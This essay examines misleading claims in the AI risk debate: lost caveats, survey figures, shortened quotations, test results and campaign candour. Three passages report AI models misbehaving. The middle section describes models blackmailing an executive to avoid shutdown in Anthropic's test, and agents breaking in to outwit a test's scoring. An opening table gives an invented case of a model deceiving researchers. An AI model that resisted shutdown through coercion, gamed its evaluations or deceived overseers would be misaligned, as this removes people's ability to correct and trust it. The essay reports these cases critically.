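Listeners are especially likely to miss an omission when they hear about research at third or fourth hand. In a 2014 BMJ article, the psychologist Petroc Sumner and colleagues studied 462 press releases on health research from British universities. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the research did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81 per cent of news stories about the research did too, compared with 18 per cent when the release did not. This suggests that much exaggeration starts before a journalist sees the research, though it doesn't prove that the releases misled the journalists.

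A finding can also lose its conditions while every version remains true. Here is an invented example about an AI model:

| Step | Wording | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | When told to reach its goal at any cost, the model gave researchers a false account of its work in 12 of 100 test runs | |
| Press release | The model gave researchers a false account of its work in 12 of 100 test runs | The instruction |
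| Headline | AI model misled researchers in safety tests | How often |
| Video | An AI misled its own researchers | That it was a test |
| Testimony | AI has already misled the people responsible for it | That it was one model in one study |

Each version is close to the one before it, so someone who checked the testimony against the video would find little wrong. But a senator who heard only the testimony would not learn that the researchers had told the model to reach its goal no matter what.

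Each person who retells the story has good reasons to shorten it. The press officer wants coverage, the editor has room for eight words, the video maker competes for viewers and the witness has five minutes. Restoring a missing condition would make the story longer and duller. Suppose each of the four retellings has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a particular condition. The chance that it reaches the hearing is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. If three such conditions survive or disappear independently, the chance that all three reach the hearing is about 7 per cent.

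An AI company's claims can lose their conditions in the same way. If its model misled nobody under ordinary instructions, the company can announce that the model was honest in ordinary tests. A news headline may then state that the model passed its honesty tests, and an executive may tell the same senator that the company's models are honest. The senator may also hear from two witnesses who learned of the experiment from different videos, and count one study as two pieces of evidence.

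### Paying for videos about AI risk

AI safety groups have begun to pay for media coverage of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes several of their programmes in 2026. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced online creators for eight weeks. In return, 60 per cent of what they published in that time had to concern AI's effects on society, from automation at work to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, which also briefs British legislators, pays established YouTube channels to cover the subject.

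These groups pay creators mainly to reach more people. ControlAI's own YouTube videos together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research thinks there is already plenty of research on how AI could escape control, but too few people who can explain it.

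Creators can also reach people whom researchers don't. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, has a mostly female audience that includes many people in the African diaspora, and she talks about AI mainly in connection with jobs. Creators who are paid don't always agree with their funders. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode paid for by ControlAI, says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed critics of the AI companies' hype.

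But alarming videos tend to draw more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot threatened blackmail when it faced shutdown, did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then drew 10 million views. He had found the basis for the new word in Anthropic's own paper. The title had no room to explain that Anthropic had invented the situation, and many people who saw it in a list of videos would never have watched long enough to find out.

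A sponsor can influence what the public hears without asking anyone to lie. Weatherall and colleagues describe how tobacco companies supported a respected scientist, Wilhelm Hueper, whose research linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were true, but they helped the companies draw attention away from cigarettes. A group that funds creators who already worry about AI can likewise increase the number of alarming videos, even though each creator is sincere. A technology company that paid enthusiasts to praise its products would have the same kind of influence.

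Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, objects that money for the opposing AI camps has polarised the field and drawn policymakers away from civil rights. The programmes' defenders can reply that people will make videos about AI anyway, and that creators who have met researchers should make better ones. Unlike a headline, a ten-minute video also has room to explain how a test worked. But the fellowship's 60 per cent rule concerns how much its creators publish about AI, so they could meet it without explaining any experiments.

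## Misleading statements in the AI debate, by kind

Campaigners, AI companies, investors and journalists have all made publicly disputed claims about AI. To judge such a claim, we need to know what the speaker relied on, what they left out and how they or their supporters defend it. A literally true claim can still mislead, and it is fair only if the missing details would not change the listener's conclusion.

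### A number without its basis

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked New York Times readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half its engineers had warned of a 10 per cent chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They then wrote that half of the more than 700 leading academics and researchers surveyed had given AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Others shortened this to "half of AI researchers".

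The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences. Only 738, or 17 per cent, replied. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better than people, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, and a quarter gave it no chance.

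AI Impacts put more direct questions to two random subgroups. It asked 149 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked another 162 people how likely this was to happen because humans failed to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But different people answered each question, and AI Impacts suggests the difference may be noise.

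In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim about half of researchers false and said the New York Times should correct it. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that only 81 people gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. But 81 is half of the 162 people who answered the question about control. About 560 people answered the broader question, and 48 per cent of them is nearly 270. Weiss-Blatt's correction therefore also gave a number without saying how many people had answered the question.

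The response rate could matter much more than the small size of the subgroup. AI Impacts chose the subgroup at random, so its 162 answers should reflect the views of all 738 respondents to within about 8 percentage points. But if half of the 17 per cent who replied put the chance at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anything from 8.5 to 91.5 per cent, depending on the people who didn't reply.

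AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly concerns the 2023 edition, gives good reasons to think the true share is not near either extreme. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95 per cent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few left in protest. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5 per cent.

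Other researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions had a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some questions asked people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider extinction a concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked the question.

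Later editions produced similar figures:

| Edition | Replies | Outcome | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Extremely bad | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Extremely bad | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Extinction or disempowerment, three wordings | 5% or 10% | 41–51% |
| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | Extinction or disempowerment, three wordings combined | 10% | 51% |

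The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on results that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It also says that the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents, and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

"Half of AI researchers" is therefore misleading. "About half of the AI researchers who answered" would be fair for the 2022 and 2024 editions, if the speaker mentions disempowerment as well as extinction. The aeroplane comparison is also misleading, because aircraft engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from tests and past flights, while AI researchers are guessing about machines that nobody has built.

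Critics of the extinction argument have their own misleading survey headline. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey asked researchers an open question about their concerns, and Portfolio reports that 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one. But the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 10.6 per cent, and 8.8 per cent mentioned misinformation. The headline's reasoning would also imply that researchers aren't concerned about misinformation, yet when AI Impacts asked directly in 2023, 86 per cent said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

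Palisade Research presented a weak sample fairly when it published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies in September 2026. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and another at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade told viewers the group was not representative, because it had found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

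### A shortened quotation

In 2023 ControlAI put a picture of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the top of its X page, beside the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." But Amodei had said in an interview that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 per cent.

The banner changed Amodei's statement in two ways. It used only the top of his range, although the middle is 17.5 per cent, or about one in six. It also replaced a catastrophe for civilisation with extinction, which is only one kind of catastrophe. If he thought that half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, his estimate for extinction would be between 5 and 12.5 per cent.

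The banner was false as a quotation, because the words were not Amodei's and don't follow from what he said. Giving only the top of the range could be excused, because a banner has little room and the figure was close to his later view. In September 2025 he gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Lack of room doesn't excuse the word "extinction", because "catastrophe" would have fitted as easily.

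It is sometimes fair to link an expert to a frightening number. In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and he confirmed this when the interviewer asked. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. A headline that gave his 10 per cent would be fair if the article included that caveat.

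### A test result without its conditions

Anthropic's blackmail experiment is probably the best-known test of an AI model's behaviour. "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of 16 models from several companies. In the main version, the model worked as an email assistant at an invented firm, with a goal such as promoting American industry. It learned from the firm's emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few ways to protect itself other than blackmail.

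Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a separate test, Claude had to state whether it thought the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in ordinary use.

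Journalists had already reported an earlier version of the experiment, in which the man with the affair was an engineer. Urbain (2025), in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, wrote for the news agency AFP that Claude, under threat of being unplugged, "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Further down, Urbain explained that such behaviour appeared only when researchers put models under extreme stress, but never mentioned that the engineer was invented. The opening is misleading, and the later explanation only partly corrects it.

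Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board for Google's cloud business, went further on television in 2026, saying that all of the models had "burrowed into systems" without permission. That isn't true of the blackmail test, in which the researchers had given the models access to the emails.

Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the study irresponsible. Sacks said that the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get the blackmail result, that blackmail was the only logical outcome of the scenario, and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming.

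His first point is important because if researchers try 200 scenarios and report one in which a model nearly always resorts to blackmail, the 96 per cent applies to that scenario and not to a typical one. But his claim about instructions is misleading. The researchers gave the model a goal but didn't tell it to blackmail anyone. In some runs they told models not to endanger people or use employees' private lives as leverage, and blackmail became less common but did not stop.

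A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team strengthened the suspicion that the company had wanted a headline. The employee told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give Anthropic something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). The remark doesn't show that the results were wrong. But anyone retelling the story should mention it, because an audience that knew of this aim would be less likely to assume that the researchers had found the behaviour by accident.

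Researchers who defend such tests reply that they are supposed to be extreme. Engineers crash cars into walls to learn what happens in an accident, without claiming that most journeys end in one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Urbain that his team was observing "a real phenomenon" and that users had also reported models lying to them. This is a good defence of the tests, but it doesn't excuse reporting the results without the test conditions.

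Sacks also said that in the year since the study, nobody had seen the behaviour outside a controlled test. He was apparently speaking before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident involved no blackmail, so his statement may still be literally true. But SMARTmania reports that the agents attacked mainly to learn how a test was scoring them so they could outwit it. A listener who took Sacks to mean that models misbehave only when researchers coax them would now be wrong.

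### A document misnamed

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public services. Campaigners then announced a protest for 12 February and at first said in their publicity that OpenAI had changed its charter. The charter is a separate document in which OpenAI promises that advanced AI will benefit all of humanity. Rewriting it to allow military work would seem to abandon the company's purpose, whereas editing the usage policy may only change the terms of service.

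The organisers properly corrected the false first version by replacing the word and adding a note admitting the mistake. But they still wrote that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, just after mentioning the deleted ban on warfare. They did not explain that the announced work was on open-source cybersecurity tools, or that OpenAI was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. OpenAI's rules still forbade customers from using its services to develop weapons.

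A few people apparently came to the protest because they thought OpenAI was helping the Pentagon fight wars. One person who had planned to attend lost interest after learning what the work was. An organiser explained that she and the people who checked the text knew the subject too well to notice how a newcomer would read it. On this account, which is believable, the corrected publicity was misleading but not deliberately deceptive. However, someone had warned her about the wording before the protest, and she could have added a sentence about cybersecurity.

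In June 2025 OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that did include work related to combat, so the protesters' fear about where OpenAI was heading was reasonable. Their publicity was still misleading, because it described work that OpenAI had already announced.

### A law read at its worst

The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter in June 2024 against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The letter claimed that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Other investors and founders repeated this claim.

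At the time, the bill did make it possible for a developer to go to prison. Developers of the largest models would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they were following its safety rules. In California, perjury means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, and the maximum sentence is four years. A developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, but one who knowingly lied on the certificate might have. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to sign a certificate.

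The investors' best defence is that the required standard of safety was vague. A founder might sign the certificate in good faith and later face a prosecutor who claimed that she must have known better. That was a reason to ask for clearer wording, but the claim in Y Combinator's letter was still false, because it left out that the crime would have been lying on the certificate. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August 2024, so anyone who repeated the claim after that was describing a threat of prison that was no longer in the bill.

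ControlAI made a similar mistake in 2023 when it attacked responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. ControlAI said these policies let a company opt out of any safety agreement if it thought a rival might win the race. The closest passage in Anthropic's policy at the time was much narrower. It discussed loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

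ControlAI could reply that such a promise was voluntary and that a company under pressure might interpret an emergency generously. That is a fair prediction about how a company might behave, but ControlAI misleadingly presented it as a description of what the policies allowed. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so this judgment applies only to the 2023 text.

### A motive in place of an argument

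Many critics of AI companies attribute the companies' safety warnings to self-interest. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who told the BBC that the warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". She argues that they draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng accuses big AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation for their own benefit. He says they call AI dangerous in order to block free, open-source competitors.

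These motives are plausible. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

But the charge doesn't fit everyone who gives the warning. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times. He said that executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. His resignation is some evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio give similar warnings without running an AI company.

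Regulatory capture is also a poor explanation for some of the companies' behaviour. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed costs on the largest developers but not on most of their small competitors. Companies might still support weaker rules that suit them, so anyone who alleges regulatory capture should name the rule and show who would gain from it.

If a company would issue a warning whatever the facts, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. The critics' charge is therefore a fair reason to look for independent evidence, but it is misleading to conclude from it that the danger is unreal.

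Campaigners use the same shortcut. After losing his primary, Alex Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs determined to prevent any check on their power", according to WYSU. His main opponents say they want a single national standard for AI because differing state rules would slow innovation and help China. They may be wrong or insincere, but their wealth doesn't show that a single standard is a bad idea. Bores also didn't mention in his statement that groups on his own side, some linked to Anthropic, had spent millions of dollars supporting him.

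Ng makes a better point about campaigners who test messages on the public. He describes a British study that found warnings of extinction had largely failed to alarm people, while warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better. He says he respects someone who sincerely fears extinction, but not an organisation that promotes whichever concern polls best. Companies test their messages too, and choosing the most persuasive of several sincere arguments is not dishonest. Message testing becomes misleading when campaigners present a concern as their reason for acting but would want the same restrictions without it.

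### Silence about AI

The two large networks that spent money on AI policy in the 2026 elections often paid for advertisements about subjects other than AI. An advertisement from Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, attacked Bores over the work his former employer, the data company Palantir, had done for the immigration authorities. Public First's affiliates praised candidates for their positions on other subjects.

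Think Big also attacked Bores over the state AI rules he supported, but viewers of advertisements that didn't mention AI would have learned little from the sponsors' names. American political advertisements have to say who paid for them, and the committees that WYSU lists include Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values, none of which has AI in its name.

The networks can reply that they were trying to win elections and that most voters cared more about other issues. They can add that the law requires them to report their spending and that journalists publish the figures. An accurate advertisement about immigration also fairly describes the candidate's record on that issue.

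When a group campaigning over AI policy runs an advertisement about another issue, the advertisement misleads viewers about why the group wants the candidate to win or lose. A Democrat who disliked Palantir's work might vote against Bores without knowing that the advertisement's sponsors mainly objected to his AI law. Viewers who favour strict AI rules might have voted for him if they had known. The same applies to a Republican who saw an advertisement about immigration from a group that wants stricter oversight of AI. Disclosure can be brief. A story about these groups' networks on WYSU, a public radio station, ends with a one-line notice that Anthropic supports NPR, which produced the story.

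### A figure without its scale

Opponents of data centres often cite the water they use. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the population of the surrounding district. The blogger Andy Masley pointed out that this couldn't be right. Someone had apparently confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger, in a figure for the population's use. Hao had relied on a figure from local officials, and she published a correction. Even with the error corrected, the project could have used a lot of water for one district.

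Other figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with researchers in California, reported that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water. The following year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about a fifteenth of a teaspoon, or roughly 0.3 millilitres. The first figure is about 1,600 times the second.

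The newspaper's estimate included water that power stations use to generate the electricity, and it assumed a fairly long answer from an older model. Altman didn't explain what his figure included. Each number might be accurate under its own assumptions, but a reader who saw only one would probably misjudge how certain it was. Altman's is the more misleading, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

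National totals can also mislead in either direction. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023. That is about half a litre a day for each American, who uses around 300 litres a day at home, so the total alone can make the consumption seem larger than it is. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed roughly twelve times as much water. A small national average can also hide heavy local use. In 2021 Google used more than a quarter of the water supplied by the city of The Dalles, in Oregon.

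Ng says public opinion of data centres' environmental impact is "far worse than the reality", because the centres are very efficient for the work they do. He gives no figures. Data centres can become more efficient at each task and still use more water every year if they do many more tasks. His efficiency claim may be true, but it would mislead a town that wants to know how much water a new data centre will use.

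### What the disputed statements have in common

Most of the missing details would have taken only a few words, so lack of space was rarely a good excuse. Harari and his co-authors could have added "of those who replied", and AFP could have called the engineer fictional. The speakers knew their subjects well, which may have made it harder to notice what their audience didn't know.

People who exposed one misleading statement often made another, so a listener who rejects a misleading claim and trusts its loudest critic may end up with a different false belief. Weiss-Blatt was right that half of a survey's respondents are not half of all AI researchers, but she left out most of the people who had answered. Sacks was right that the scenario was artificial, but wrong that the model was following instructions to blackmail someone.

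Nearly every error favoured the speaker's side. That isn't strong evidence of dishonesty, because mistakes that help the other side seldom start a public dispute. These statements were also chosen because somebody disputed them, so they can't show whether campaigners or their opponents mislead people more often. To find out, researchers would have to randomly sample each side's public statements and give them to checkers who don't know who made them.

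## How candid a public campaign should be

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described to the magazine *Discover* a conflict that anyone who campaigns on a scientific subject will face. He said that as scientists, he and his colleagues had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt. As human beings, they also wanted to prevent disastrous climate change, and for that they needed press coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios" and make simple, dramatic statements that hardly mentioned their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He then added, "I hope that means being both", which people who quote him usually leave out.

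Schneider (1996) complained that his critics almost always dropped that last sentence. The economist Julian Simon had printed "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" as Schneider's own words, and told the editor of his mistake only after the issue was in print. But a reader of Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) saw no substantial difference between the shortened quotation and the full one. In the last sentence, Schneider hopes for both effectiveness and honesty, but he doesn't explain how someone with twenty seconds on television can achieve both.

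Schneider had two practical suggestions. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988), an editorial he wrote after a season of heat and drought, he compared a region's weather to dice with 120 faces. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with hot ones, but a single hot summer can't show whether the dice are loaded. If 40 faces are hot on fair dice and 60 on loaded ones, one hot summer is only 1.5 times as likely with loaded dice, but five in a row are about 7.6 times as likely. Schneider feared that if people took one hot summer as proof and the next was cold, scientists would lose their credibility.

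His other suggestion was to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. This helps only people who look for them, so the short version still has to be fair by itself.

### The case for saying "extinction"

Some people who work on AI risk also hold back because they expect officials to find their main fear absurd. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked this habit in "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" (2023). They describe people who privately want all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly support only what seems politically possible. Leahy and Alfour call this lying even when every statement is true, because it predictably gives listeners false beliefs.

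They also argue that people who stay silent make it harder for everyone else to be honest. Suppose 60 of 100 safety researchers want a halt but only ten say so. A legislator who has read all their public statements will think a halt is a fringe idea and treat the ten as fringe figures.

One reader objected that most people wouldn't call it lying to withhold a belief, and that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Both points are right. Withholding a belief is at worst misleading by omission. But a researcher who wants a halt and asks an official for audits can mention both in the same meeting. If she hides that she wants a halt, the official may conclude that audits would satisfy her.

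MIRI (2024) adopted candour as its communications strategy. Its stated aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it gives three reasons for saying so bluntly: many other groups already offer a diluted message that their own staff don't privately believe, audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and governments won't take such a drastic step unless they understand why anyone is asking for it. MIRI accepts that some officials may ignore it or stop inviting it for a while.

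In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), the institute's president, Nate Soares, offers some evidence that bluntness works. He reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one praised it with reservations and one had no time. He also reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

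Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from Governor Newsom's veto. Soares had advised the bill's authors to say much more openly that AI could cause extinction. He thinks politicians took the bill for ordinary industrial regulation because it required so little. His friend thought that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto didn't show which of them was right. Newsom signed the weaker SB 53 a year later, which supports the friend's view, but that law does far less than the shutdown Soares wants.

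Alfour, who now works with ControlAI, claims clearer evidence in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). Experts had warned the group that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding rules. ControlAI raised both anyway when it briefed British lawmakers, and by early 2026 it had met more than 150 of them and won the support of 112. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

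A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. He added that 33 MPs had signed another recent motion, which he took as a sign of general dislike of AI. He looked up five of the 35 and found just one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. ControlAI's results show that many politicians will listen to a warning about extinction and sign their names to it, but not that a milder message would have achieved less. To learn that, someone would have to brief similar legislators with each message and compare what they did afterwards.

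Candour also doesn't ensure that a speaker's beliefs track the truth, because the speaker may have formed them badly or kept them when the evidence changed. MIRI partly recognises this, since it wants to keep arguing with technical experts who can hold its claims to a high standard.

### The case for a simpler message

Other campaigners reason that most people pay little attention. Someone who half-hears "Human-level AI may arrive soon, although experts disagree" might remember only the disagreement. If people will remember only part of a message anyway, campaigners may prefer to say only the part they think matters most.

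Limited space is a good reason to write short sentences, but it doesn't justify false certainty. "AI could kill everyone" has as many words as "AI will kill everyone", so a campaigner who doesn't believe the second saves no space by using it.

A campaign can also simplify its message by choosing a different subject. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. A campaign that wants people to sign petitions and write to legislators therefore has a strong incentive to talk about something other than extinction.

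Officials may react similarly. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. The former employee had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. It also takes a long time to explain how an AI system might seize power. The former employee was often tempted to mention that fear briefly and spend the rest of the meeting on terrorism and cyberattacks, which are real dangers and lead more directly to the policies under discussion.

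Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four objections to campaigning on other AI dangers instead of extinction. People notice when someone argues for a cause they consider secondary. Officials are often more worried about superintelligence than campaigners expect. Rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't prevent a superintelligence from escaping control. And there may not be time to lead the public gradually from familiar dangers to the main one.

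The third objection is the strongest, but it applies more to some measures than to others. Audits and incident reports could help with both bioterrorism and loss of control, whereas a ban on deepfakes would do very little about loss of control. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction risk did not make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Campaigners can therefore mention extinction without much fear of distracting people from job losses or discrimination.

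Tone can mislead too. The former employee gives the example of policy experts who say that AI has immense potential and immense risks, so governments should balance innovation and safety. An expert who thinks everyone might die could say this truthfully, but an official who heard it would not guess how frightened the expert was.

### A reputation that campaigners share

Habryka worries most about what happens when outsiders discover what campaigners have left out. He describes people in Washington who try to recruit friends into important policy jobs while asking them to keep quiet about how well they know one another. If the public finds out, he argues, it can't tell what else they are hiding and may distrust everyone connected with AI safety. He thinks such suspicion became reasonable after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading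 donor to effective altruist causes, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Campaign groups that share a reputation can easily damage it, because a group can harm the whole movement by doing what seems sensible for itself. Suppose there are ten groups, and an exaggeration gains the group that makes it 3 points of influence but reduces every group's influence by 1 point through lost trust. The group that exaggerates comes out 2 points ahead. But if all ten exaggerate once, each gains 3 points and loses 10, leaving it 7 points worse off.

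Neither participant in the dialogue asks for complete openness. The former employee suggests that people may keep their affiliations private if they answer honestly when asked and never tell others to play them down. A senator asked Jason Matheny, a policy expert, how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might arrive. Matheny replied that he didn't know, and Habryka criticises that answer as evasive. The criticism may be unfair, because nobody knows, but Matheny could have avoided it by adding how worried he was.

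People who call for candour have faced the same criticism. The former employee says that Conjecture often left out information knowing this would mislead people. According to Habryka, Alfour pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy harder. Conjecture had given the former employee a somewhat different account. Outsiders can't easily check these private episodes, but ControlAI, a group Conjecture staff launched, publicly misattributed the "one in four" quotation to Dario Amodei.

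### The deepfake campaign

Before ControlAI focused on extinction risk, it ran a campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. The campaign's web page warned that anyone could make one from a single photograph or a ten-second voice clip, and that people often used them for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse.

In a comment on Alfour's essay, Habryka called the campaign misleading. He said it relied on cherry-picked statistics to make deepfakes seem a bigger problem than they are. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because it mainly wanted to slow AI down. He argued that heavily regulating AI to stop deepfakes would not be worth the downsides if there were no risk of extinction.

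Alfour replied that the page summarised its arguments for ordinary readers and that a longer policy report set them out in full. He pointed out that most people find sexual images made without consent abhorrent, whatever they think about extinction. He also asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the danger and invited him to make the case against regulation.

Habryka's comment didn't identify any of the statistics he objected to, so it doesn't show that the page exaggerated. His charge of bad faith is a guess. According to Alfour, ControlAI also talked about extinction while it was running its short campaigns, which would be odd for a group trying to hide that concern.

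But a visitor who saw only the deepfake page might not have known about the group's other work. Alfour says ControlAI took up short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", which suggests that fighting deepfakes was not its main purpose. He has also defended the view that policy groups that believe in extinction risk should make this abundantly clear. By that standard, a page about deepfakes should include a line such as "We campaign against deepfakes, but our greatest concern is that AI could cause human extinction." Readers could still support the campaign, knowing that they were also supporting the group's work on extinction risk.

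### What admitting doubts costs

Campaigners who leave out their doubts usually assume that admitting them would lose support. Two meta-analyses suggest that this depends on whether the campaigner can answer those doubts. Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) each combined the results of many experiments comparing one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned the other side. Both found that messages that stated and answered the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that mentioned the arguments without answering them tended to be less persuasive.

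These effects are small. O'Keefe estimated a correlation of about 0.08 for messages that answered the other side. If half of a large audience agreed with a campaign overall, that would mean about 54 per cent of people who heard both sides agreed, compared with 46 per cent of those who heard one. The result gives campaigners a reason to admit, for example, that AI models usually behave well, and then explain why this may not last. It gives them less reason to raise an objection when the honest reply is "we don't know".

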